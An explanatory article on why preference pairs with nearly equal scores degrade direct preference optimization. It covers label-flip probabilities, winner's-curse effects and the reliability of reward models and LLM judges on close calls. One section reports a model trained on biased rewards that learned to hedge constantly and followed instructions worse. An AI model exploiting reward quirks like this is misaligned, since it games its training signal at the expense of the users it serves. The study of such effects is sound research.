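# Why preference pairs with nearly equal scores hurt direct preference optimization

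## Preference pairs, score gaps and near ties

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score meant to predict human preference, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high scores. DPO skips both steps and trains on the pairs directly.

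Much of the data developers use for DPO comes with scores. A language model or a reward model has rated both responses in each pair, and the one with the higher rating is labeled as chosen. Sometimes the two ratings are nearly equal, but DPO trains on these pairs the same way it trains on pairs with a clear winner. In several experiments, including such pairs has made the trained model worse.

### What DPO does with a pair

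The prompt is $x$, the chosen response is $y_w$ (the winner), and the rejected response is $y_l$ (the loser). The model being trained is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$. Its weights are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO training.

To get from preferences to numbers, DPO borrows a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

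$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The model has no outcome for a tie, so when two responses are equally good, it still picks a winner at random.

RLHF looks for the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and the drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has a known exact solution:

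$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high-reward responses, and a small $\beta$ permits a strong reweighting. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it is hopeless in practice, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

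$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it drops out of the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. The remaining term, with the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, is the implicit reward of a response. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the implicit gap, $d_\theta$. DPO picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimizing

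$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d_\theta)\big], \qquad d_\theta = \beta\,\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. Grouped by model in this way, the implicit gap is $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log odds of the chosen response against the rejected one. At the first training step the policy and the reference are the same model, so every implicit gap is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training then doubles the probability of a chosen response and halves that of its rejected partner. The implicit gap becomes $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2)$, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.626.

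This formula contains no scores. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser observe in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that the objective "uses the preference direction but not its strength." A pair that a judge rated 10 against 2 has the same loss as a pair rated 7.5 against 7 if their implicit gaps are equal. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), a study of image generators, also criticizes DPO for treating clear wins and noise-level differences equally.

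### Where the pairs and their scores come from

In the original method, the model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. This choice alone gives no score gap, but many datasets include more detail. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. In MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs, four annotators per pair say which response they prefer and whether it is significantly or only slightly better, or they mark the two as tied. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rate each response's helpfulness separately, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the score gap is the difference between the ratings.

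Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so much open research uses an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate or compare responses. The best-known dataset built this way is *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has 63,967 prompts. Four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4 also wrote a critique of each answer with an overall rating.

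Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, turned each set of four rated answers into a pair by taking the answer with the highest mean score as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random instead of always taking the worst answer because they wanted more variety and a more challenging training task. One time in three, the rejected answer is the runner-up, and if it has the same score as the chosen answer, the pair has no gap. Many DPO experiments use the resulting dataset, UltraFeedback Binarized, which has 61,100 training pairs according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

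A third recipe uses only the model being trained and a reward model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt, scored them with the reward model PairRM, and kept the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, plotted the rewards of 400 responses to a single prompt and found them close to a normal distribution. The best and worst of five draws from a normal distribution are about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, so this recipe tends to produce wide gaps. But the standard deviation varies between prompts, and if the model gives five similar answers to a simple question, even the best and worst can have nearly equal scores.

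A score gap of 1.0 has no fixed meaning across these recipes. On pairs where annotators agreed, Zhang and colleagues report an average gap of 7.33 for one reward model on MultiPref and 1.57 for another on HelpSteer2. These averages differ because the two models score on different scales. A near tie is therefore a pair whose score gap is small compared with the error of whatever produced the scores.

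### Score gap, implicit gap and wording

Papers on this subject use "similar", "difficult" and "small-margin" rather freely, and the words can refer to three properties that need not go together.

A small score gap means the scorer rated both responses about the same. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from UltraFeedback. In reply to the prompt "Hello! How have you been?", one response explains at some length that an AI has no feelings and then offers help. The other is "I'm doing well, thank you for asking! How about you?" Both are rated 7.0, though they have almost no wording in common.

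A small implicit gap means that training has not yet changed the odds between the two responses much from those under the reference policy. Another UltraFeedback pair answers a question about how many chloroplasts a hyena has. The chosen response explains that animals have none, and the rejected one says around 100. Their ratings are 10.0 and 2.0, about as wide a score gap as the dataset contains, yet the pair's implicit gap is exactly zero at the first step of DPO, as it is for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) distinguishes the two gaps as the explicit and implicit reward margins. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit gap to choose training pairs. It is doubtful that this gap indicates much about a pair's quality, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses pairs from Anthropic's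 helpfulness data to argue that it may not.

Similarity in wording depends only on the text, so two responses that are worded alike can have close scores or very different ones. Asked to replace the word "INSERT" in a sentence with something creative, one model wrote that "we need to INFUSE a few more ideas into the brainstorming session", and another wrote the same sentence with "to" instead of "into". GPT-4 gave both 8.0. But a one-word change can also make a correct response wrong, as when one response names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the other names Sydney.

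Mixing these properties affects how to read the experiments. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how "tied pairs" affect DPO on translation and summarization. For translation, they paired the two different translations of each sentence with the closest scores on BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, so a tie meant a small score gap. The summarization data had no such scores, so they first trained a model with DPO and then took the pair with the smallest implicit gap for each prompt. Pang and colleagues define difficulty by the rating gap, but explain the harm from difficult pairs in terms of "two nearly identical responses". In their own measurements on UltraFeedback, however, rating gaps correlated positively with the gaps assigned by a separate reward model but negatively with the distance between the two responses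 in an embedding model, a rough measure of difference in meaning. Small-gap pairs were, if anything, further apart. Pang and colleagues suspect the embedding model is at fault, but the result still doesn't support the idea that a typical small-gap pair is two near-copies of one text.

### Why two scores come out close

Some responses are equally good. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, cite a pair from UltraFeedback Binarized that answers a question about Ninette de Valois's profession. Both responses say that she was a ballet dancer, a choreographer and the founder of the Royal Ballet, and both have a score of 8.5. They differ in order and format, and one adds a statement of its confidence. The dataset still marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A better judge could not correct this label, because neither response is better.

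In other cases people hold firm and opposite views, and averaging hides them. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first response is 356 words long and the second 53, and annotators split according to the length they prefer. If half of them strongly prefer the long answer and half the short one, the mean scores are equal even though nobody thinks the responses are equally good. Zhang and colleagues found disagreement over which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases where annotators reported only ties or slight preferences. More than three quarters of the disagreements involved issues such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Factual and similar errors contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Disagreement does not always produce a small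 score gap, though, and the reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave many contested pairs gaps similar to those of pairs on which everyone agreed.

Other pairs differ in quality, but the scorer misses the difference. In a 1967 passage that Chen and colleagues quote, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper wrote that some judges cannot express a preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences. An LLM judge is also limited by a coarse scale. The ratings in Pang and colleagues' examples move in half points, so any smaller difference in quality is either lost or rounded up. One of those examples is a garbled question about how many hands a carob tree has. One response says that trees have no hands and describes the branches and pods instead. The other says twice that it does not know what the user means. Many readers would prefer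 the first, but GPT-4 gave both 7.0. In a pair like this, one response is better, but the dataset may label the other as preferred.

The score gap alone cannot distinguish pairs with interchangeable answers from contested pairs or pairs where a more accurate judge would have found a winner. A developer who drops every pair with a gap below some threshold therefore removes all three kinds.

### How common near ties are

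Exact ties alone make up a sizeable share of the common datasets. The HelpSteer shares below are calculated from Khorasani and colleagues' pair counts before and after removing ties. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare two anonymous models.

| Dataset | Who judged | Exact ties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, all pairs | GPT-4 | 17.0% | Guo and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback Binarized | GPT-4 | 12.1% | Guo and colleagues |
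| Chatbot Arena conversations | Website users | 29.4% | Guo and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | Paid annotators | 22.0% (1,911 of 8,677) | Khorasani and colleagues |
| HelpSteer3 preferences | Paid annotators | 5.6% (2,160 of 38,459) | Khorasani and colleagues |

The human-labelled sets at least mark ties, so a developer can remove them. UltraFeedback Binarized labels one response in each tied pair as chosen and the other as rejected, so a training script that reads only those two fields cannot detect the ties.

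Pairs with a small but non-zero gap are even more common. Pang and colleagues report that about half the pairs differ by less than 1.0 rating point, both in UltraFeedback and in a set of some 7,000 pairs that the data company Argilla compiled from several sources. For UltraFeedback, that is probably a slight overstatement. They also count 18,653 pairs (about 30% of the dataset) with a gap below 1.0 and 30,653 (about half) with a gap below 1.5. Ratings move in half-point steps, so a gap below 1.5 is at most 1.0, and it is safer to say that half the pairs differ by a point or less. They count 7,387 pairs with a gap under 0.5, which is 12.1% of 61,100. Guo and colleagues found the same share to be exact ties, so nearly all of these pairs presumably have no gap.

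### Why a tie ought to be harmless

On paper, none of this should matter much. Let $\gamma$ be the true probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. Chen and colleagues point out that the ideal DPO policy has an implicit gap of

$$d^* = \log \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

For a true tie, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the ideal gap is zero, so the policy should keep the same odds between the two responses as the reference policy. The only effect of a tied pair would then be to weakly hold the model near its starting point.

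Chen and colleagues confirmed the braking effect in experiments where adding tied pairs to the training data kept DPO models closer to the reference policy. These models were also worse at translation and summarization than models trained without the ties, at nearly every distance from the reference. Slower training alone doesn't explain this, because models that had moved equally far should then have done equally well with or without ties. Near ties can make DPO less effective without leaving a model worse than it was before training. Xiao and colleagues trained 84 models on pairs with gaps of various sizes, and although the smallest gaps gave poor results, none of the models fell below its starting point.

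The formula for the ideal gap describes a policy that has learned the true preference probability. A real dataset usually has only one label per pair, and for a near tie that label has close to an even chance of marking the worse response as chosen. Training on these pairs harms the model, even though one might expect the correct and incorrect labels to cancel out over thousands of pairs and leave it roughly unchanged.

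## How a small gap produces a wrong label

A score measures quality with some error. If the errors in two scores are larger than the difference in quality between the responses, the worse response often gets the higher score and becomes the chosen response in the pair. This is more likely when the quality gap is small relative to the error.

### Flip probability at a known true gap

Suppose one response is truly better than another by an amount $\Delta$. A scorer gives each response its true quality plus an error, and the two errors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, come independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The observed gap is

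$$d = \Delta + e_1 - e_2$$

The variances of independent errors add up, so $e_1 - e_2$ is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. A flip happens when the errors outweigh the true gap and $d$ comes out negative:

$$\varepsilon(\Delta) = P(e_1 - e_2 < -\Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. With $s = 1$, the flip probability is 47% at a true gap of 0.1, 24% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 3. The flip probability depends only on the ratio of $\Delta$ to $s$, so it stays the same if the rating scale is stretched, which multiplies both by the same factor. If the judge's error is halved, the same flip probability occurs at half the gap.

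The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this model of comparisons in 1927. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) uses it to simulate the mistakes of an imperfect reward model. Errors that affect both responses equally cancel in the subtraction, so a judge who is too generous to every answer to a prompt can still rank the answers correctly.

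### Flip probability at an observed gap

Developers see $d$ and never $\Delta$. To get from one to the other, they need to know how widely the true gaps vary. Take the difference between the first and second response in each pair, before anyone labels them, and suppose that these true gaps follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. By Bayes' rule, the true gap of a pair with observed gap $d$ is then normal, with

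$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 2s^2}\,d, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{2s^2\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 2s^2}$$

The label goes to the response with the higher score, so it is wrong if the true gap has the opposite sign to $d$. For a positive $d$ the probability is the mean divided by the standard deviation, with a minus sign, put through $\Phi$:

$$P(\Delta < 0 \mid d) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-d\,\tau}{\sqrt{2s^2(\tau^2 + 2s^2)}}\right)$$

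With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, the label is wrong about 45% of the time at an observed gap of 0.2, 28% at 1 and 4% at 3. At an observed gap of zero, as in the exact ties in UltraFeedback Binarized, the formula gives 50% for any values of $s$ and $\tau$.

In this example, about 20% of the labels are wrong. Pairs with an observed gap below 1 make up 32% of the dataset but account for 63% of the wrong labels. Dropping them would cut the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs to about 11%.

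The result depends heavily on $\tau$. If the responses in a dataset are mostly of similar quality, so that $\tau$ is only 0.5, a pair with an observed gap of 3 has a 24% chance of a wrong label instead of 4%, because large observed gaps in such a dataset are mostly due to large errors. A threshold that works well on one dataset may therefore let through many wrong labels on another, even with the same scorer.

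### The best and worst of many samples

The mean true gap in the formula above is smaller than the observed gap $d$. With $s = 1$ and $\tau = 2$ it is two thirds of $d$, so pairs with an observed gap of 3 have an average true gap of 2. The response with the higher score tends to be better, but its score also tends to be too high, and the other response's score tends to be too low.

Choosing the highest and lowest scores from a larger set makes the overstatement bigger. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this effect in systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the best test score. The same formula applies to responses. Let $q$ be the standard deviation of true quality among $K$ responses to a prompt, and let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77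 for sixteen. On average, the highest score exceeds the true quality of its response by

$$\frac{s^2}{q^2 + s^2}\,\sqrt{q^2 + s^2}\;\kappa_K$$

By symmetry, the lowest score is too low by the same amount, so the observed gap exceeds the true gap by twice that amount. Setting $q = \sqrt{2}$ gives a $\tau$ of 2 for two randomly chosen responses. With $s = 1$ and five responses per prompt, as in the SimPO recipe, the observed gap between the best and worst responses averages 4.0, while the true gap averages 2.7. With sixteen responses, the averages are 6.1 and 4.1.

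The effect can be much larger when candidates differ little. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions and tested the rewrites on small sets of questions. With 16 questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of model leaderboards, reports simulated comparisons between two models. When their true accuracies differ by half a percentage point, the worse model wins 43.4% of the comparisons, and the winner's score overstates its true accuracy by 1.23 points on average. When the true difference is 10 points, the overstatement is less than 0.01 points.

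If the spread of true quality is the same for every prompt, labels on best-and-worst pairs are no less reliable than the formula for an observed gap predicts, because the formula already allows for lucky errors. A pair with an observed gap of 4.0 then has only a 1% chance of a wrong label. But the formula understates the risk for prompts whose responses are unusually similar in quality. Suppose that all five responses are equally good. With independent errors and $s = 1$, the best and worst scores still differ by 2.3 on average, entirely because of error. A developer who used the dataset-wide $\tau$ of 2 would put the chance of a wrong label at 9%, even though the choice is arbitrary. Filtering by score gap would probably keep this pair.

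### Uniform and gap-dependent errors

Several methods for training on noisy preferences make the simpler assumption that every label is equally likely to be reversed. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that this probability, $\varepsilon$, is below one half. They treat $\varepsilon$ as known in their theory and choose it by cross-validation in practice. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO, an earlier variant, also uses one rate for the whole dataset.

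Simulations often use a third rule, the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a label is correct with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The constant $\beta$ represents the annotator's precision and is different from the $\beta$ in the DPO loss. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that this logistic rule and Thurstone's normal rule both follow from noisy scores, with different error distributions. In their experiments, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 lowers the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses a similar rule for labels that mark which of two pairs has the stronger preference. These labels flip most often when the two preferences are about equally strong.

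The table compares the probability that a label favours the worse response under each assumption.

| True gap | Normal errors, $s=1$ | Logistic rule, $\beta=1$ | Uniform flips, 20% | Logistic rule plus 20% uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 48% | 20% | 49% |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 2% | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 20% | 20% |

The normal and logistic rules barely differ for near ties. A uniform rate of 20% is too low for near ties and far too high for clear wins. But Chowdhury and colleagues apply their flips to labels that already follow the Bradley-Terry model, as in the last column. Their "true" preference is itself a random draw, so for a near tie it favours the worse response almost half the time even before any flip. Their $\varepsilon$ covers a different kind of mistake, such as a careless click, which can happen on any pair.

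Gao and colleagues tested three of these error types on summarization and dialogue with a small language model, T5-Large. They treated a larger reward model's scores as the true quality and adjusted each type of error to produce the same overall share of wrong labels. The three types did about the same damage to DPO, but filtering helped with only two of them. Keeping only pairs with a predicted preference probability above 0.8 improved the trained models when the errors were normal or logistic, even though it removed more than half the data. It didn't help with uniform flips, because the share of wrong labels was the same at every gap. However, they computed the filter from the error-free rewards, and a real developer has only the noisy ones.

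Could a training method find the flipped labels and turn them back? Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a limit on this. Imagine an analyst who knows the exact preference probability for a pair, sees a single label, and has to guess whether someone reversed it. If reversal is as likely as not beforehand, the analyst's error rate is at least

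$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{|d^*|}}$$

where $d^*$ is the ideal implicit gap, the log odds that people prefer one response to the other. The minimum is 5% at a gap of 3 and 48% at 0.1. At a gap of zero, a reversed label has exactly the same distribution as an honest one, so there is nothing to detect. Luo and colleagues also show that finding every flip in a dataset of $n$ pairs requires gaps of about $\log n$. For the 61,100 pairs of UltraFeedback Binarized that is about 11, meaning that people would choose the worse response about once in 61,000 comparisons. No realistic set of preferences is that clear-cut, and near ties are the furthest from it.

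Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own flip probability. Their method, FA-DPO, first assumes a true preference with probability $p$ and then a flip with probability $\varepsilon_x$, so the probability of the observed label is

$$(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

Xu and colleagues predict the flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ with a logistic regression, which they train alternately with the language model. The regression's inputs are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. The score gap is not an input. In a test with artificial flips, the predicted flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the real ones, but the test was favourable because another logistic model had generated the flips. For their experiments with artificial flips on UltraFeedback,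 Xu and colleagues also removed every pair with a score gap of 0.5 or less to start from cleaner labels. This left 42,400 of 61,100 pairs, so those results provide little evidence about near ties.

FA-DPO's inputs stay the same if the chosen and rejected labels are swapped. Its regression can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when one response is much longer, but not that the judge favours the longer one.

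### When the errors point the same way

The errors described so far are random, so they would largely cancel out across thousands of near ties. But a scorer's errors are often systematic. Many judges and reward models give higher scores to long answers, confident answers or bulleted lists, and these biases affect every pair they score.

Suppose a judge adds one point to the longer response in each pair, on top of random errors with $s = 1$. With a true gap of 0.1, the flip probability is 22% if the longer response is better and 74% if it is worse. When the two cases are equally common, 48% of labels are wrong, almost the same as the 47% without the bias, but the longer response now wins 76% of the time. A developer who checked only the error rate would see almost no change, even though the labels now strongly and consistently favor longer responses. The same bias affects far fewer labels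 when the true gap is 3. It raises the flip probability from 2% to 8% if the longer response is worse, and lowers it to 0.2% if the longer response is better.

How the data is collected can make this worse. In Sun and colleagues' derivation, the randomness comes from drawing a new annotator, with their own biases, from a population for each comparison. Some annotators prefer long answers and others short ones. But when one LLM judge labels the whole dataset, every label is subject to the same set of biases, and asking the judge again will mostly repeat them.

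*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both kinds of error. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and measured how often its implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs correctly. They flipped labels at random in one series of runs and according to length in another, so that the labels favoured shorter responses. At length-dependent flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The flips were not limited to near ties, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm biased labels on near ties alone would do. Gao and colleagues' finding of equal damage covers only errors with no consistent direction, so it may not hold for a judge that favours longer responses.

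One might hope to avoid the problem with a more accurate scorer. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that accuracy as usually measured is no protection. They suppose that the true quality $u$ of a response is a whole number, so that many responses to a prompt are exactly equal, and that the reward model's score is

$$r(y) = k\,u(y) + c + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < \tfrac{k}{2}$$

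Here $k$ is the number of points the scorer adds per level of quality, $c$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is everything else that affects the score, such as style. If two responses differ in quality, their scores differ by at least $k$ before $\eta$ is added. The two $\eta$ terms together always shift that difference by less than $k$, so the better response always gets the higher score. This scorer would get 100% on a benchmark where every question has a better and a worse answer. But if the responses are equally good, the first two terms cancel and the score gap is $\eta(y_1) - \eta(y_2)$. The scorer will nearly always score one of them higher because of style or something else unrelated to quality.

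A developer could treat small gaps as ties, but this would discard some real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues calculate the effect when $\eta$ is spread evenly over its range and differing responses are one level apart. If the developer treats gaps smaller than $tk$ as ties, they correctly identify true ties with probability $t(2-t)$ and real differences with probability $1 - t^2/2$. At $t = 0.1$, these probabilities are 19% and 99.5%. Their average is highest at $t = 2/3$, where the developer still mistakes one tie in nine for a real difference and discards two real differences in nine.

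Real reward models behave much like this. Viswanathan and colleagues used the reward model Skywork V1 to score answers to a request for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner. Barbora Strýcová got −1.7 and Hsieh Su-wei got −8.2, although they won the women's doubles together. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, slightly below the −18.8 for Jack Sock, a wrong answer. On a benchmark of questions with several correct answers, Skywork V1 ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 99.2% of the time. But it scored only 42.4% of pairs of equally good answers as ties, even though any gap below a tenth of the normalized score range counted as a tie. Averaging four scores, each computed with a random part of the network switched off, left that figure at 42.2%. Averaging should have reduced random error, so most of these differences probably come from consistent biases in the model's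 scoring.

Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether a language model can learn such a preference. They trained reward models on pairs in which, mostly, one response followed the instructions and the other did not. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, both responses were equally correct, and the label always favoured the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". They then trained a language model on the resulting rewards, using reinforcement learning rather than DPO. With 20% of such pairs, the model learned to hedge constantly and became worse at following instructions. It answered one riddle with "possibly a nightclub or a bar but most likely a Casino". With 10%, it still followed instructions less well by the end of training.

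## How reliable reward models, judges and people are on close calls

If scoring errors are about the same size for every pair, wrong labels should be most common when the two responses are closest in quality. Testing this requires a measure of the quality gap that does not come from the scorer being tested, because a pair that a reward model badly misjudges can look like one with a clear winner. Researchers have used the strength of human preferences, human ratings of each response, or questions with known answers. Studies report accuracy by gap size much less often than overall accuracy, which does not show which pairs the errors occur on.

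### Reward models

Meta's report on its Llama 2 language models, *Llama 2* (2023), gives an early breakdown of reward model accuracy by how strongly human annotators said they preferred one response to the other. Meta tested two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, on 1,000 held-out examples from each batch of annotations. More recent benchmarks often divide their results by subject instead.

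An experiment with artificial preferences in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) isolates the effect of the gap. The researchers gave every response a known score and generated preferences from these scores with the Bradley-Terry model. They then repeated this with scores that kept the same order but spaced the responses evenly:

$$r_{\text{rank}}(x,y) = -1 + \frac{2\,\text{rank}(y)}{m}$$

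Here $m$ is the number of responses to the prompt, so no two scores are closer than $2/m$. Models trained on the evenly spaced version ranked responses much more accurately, particularly when there was little data. The improvement was clearest on pairs with the smallest gaps. The correct order was the same in both versions, so the size of the gaps must explain the difference. The experiment does not give an error rate for any real reward model, but it suggests that reward models learn least about the order of close responses.

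*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the extreme case, in which several answers are equally good. Its Ties domain, one of six, has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones. A reward model scores each answer separately. To do well, it must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the margin between correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red a score of 5, green 3 and brown 0. The margin is 3 and the spread is 2, so it passes. If green scored 2 instead, the ranking would still be right, but the margin of 2 would be smaller than the spread of 3.

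The leading models on the benchmark scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall average, scored 81.2. Training data can make a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the best scored 62.4 on Ties with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both.

Passing the test does not make labels on tied pairs meaningful, because a developer who pairs red with green would still label red as chosen. But if the scores of equally good answers differ by more than the margin, no threshold on the score gap can separate arbitrary differences from real ones.

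Reward models can also disagree about which pairs are close. In *Less is More* (2025), Deng, Zhong and colleagues used one strong reward model to select, for each prompt, the pair of language model responses with the largest score gap. A second reward model, with similar results on the original RewardBench, gave the two responses in some of these pairs close scores.

Random error alone would produce some of this disagreement. In the earlier example, with an error of $s = 1$ and true gaps with a standard deviation of $\tau = 2$, the best and worst of five responses had an average observed gap of 4.0. If a second scorer, just as accurate but with independent errors, rated a pair with that gap, its own gap would average 2.7. In 18% of cases its gap would be below 1, including 7% in which it would score the other response higher. So two reward models can disagree in this way even if they are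 equally accurate.

Some of the disagreement is systematic. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers by eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that the reward models slightly favoured answers from the language model they were built on or its close relatives. This bias should matter most when two answers are otherwise about equal, but the researchers did not analyse close pairs separately.

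For the same reason, agreement between related scorers is weaker evidence than it looks. On UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues found that the implicit reward gaps of two Llama models of different sizes correlated strongly with each other, but only weakly with a separate reward model's score gaps. The two Llama models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### LLM judges and swapped answers

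A simple way to check an LLM judge is to show it the same two answers in the opposite order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang did this with LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 adversarial pairs. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, changed its verdict on 32.0% of them. Models from the company MiniMax changed theirs on between 11.7% and 14.7%. These rates cover the whole benchmark, so they don't show whether the changes were on close pairs.

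The best recent judges are much less sensitive to the order of the answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff gave LLM judges 439 pairs from public DPO datasets, twice in the original order and once with the answers swapped. To correct for chance, they subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed on repetition from the rate at which they changed after swapping. With this correction, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It changed 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, both older judges.

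*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) breaks down how consistently LLM judges choose between two texts by the gap between the texts in human judgments. It used 200 English school texts from the CLEAR dataset, in which teachers had compared texts by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which people had graded from 1 to 6. Six fairly small LLM judges compared each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge chose the same text both times, for the quarter of pairs with the smallest human gap and the quarter with the largest.

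| Judge | School texts, close | School texts, far | Essays, close | Essays, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 74% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 70% | 92% | 65% | 94% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% | 78% | 95% |

Every judge was less consistent on close pairs. GPT-5.4-mini failed to repeat its choice on 34% of the closest pairs of school texts, compared with 4% of the pairs furthest apart. The true contrast is probably larger for the essays, because grades from 1 to 6 measure quality coarsely. These results are good evidence that position bias occurs mostly on close pairs, although judging school texts differs somewhat from judging chatbot answers.

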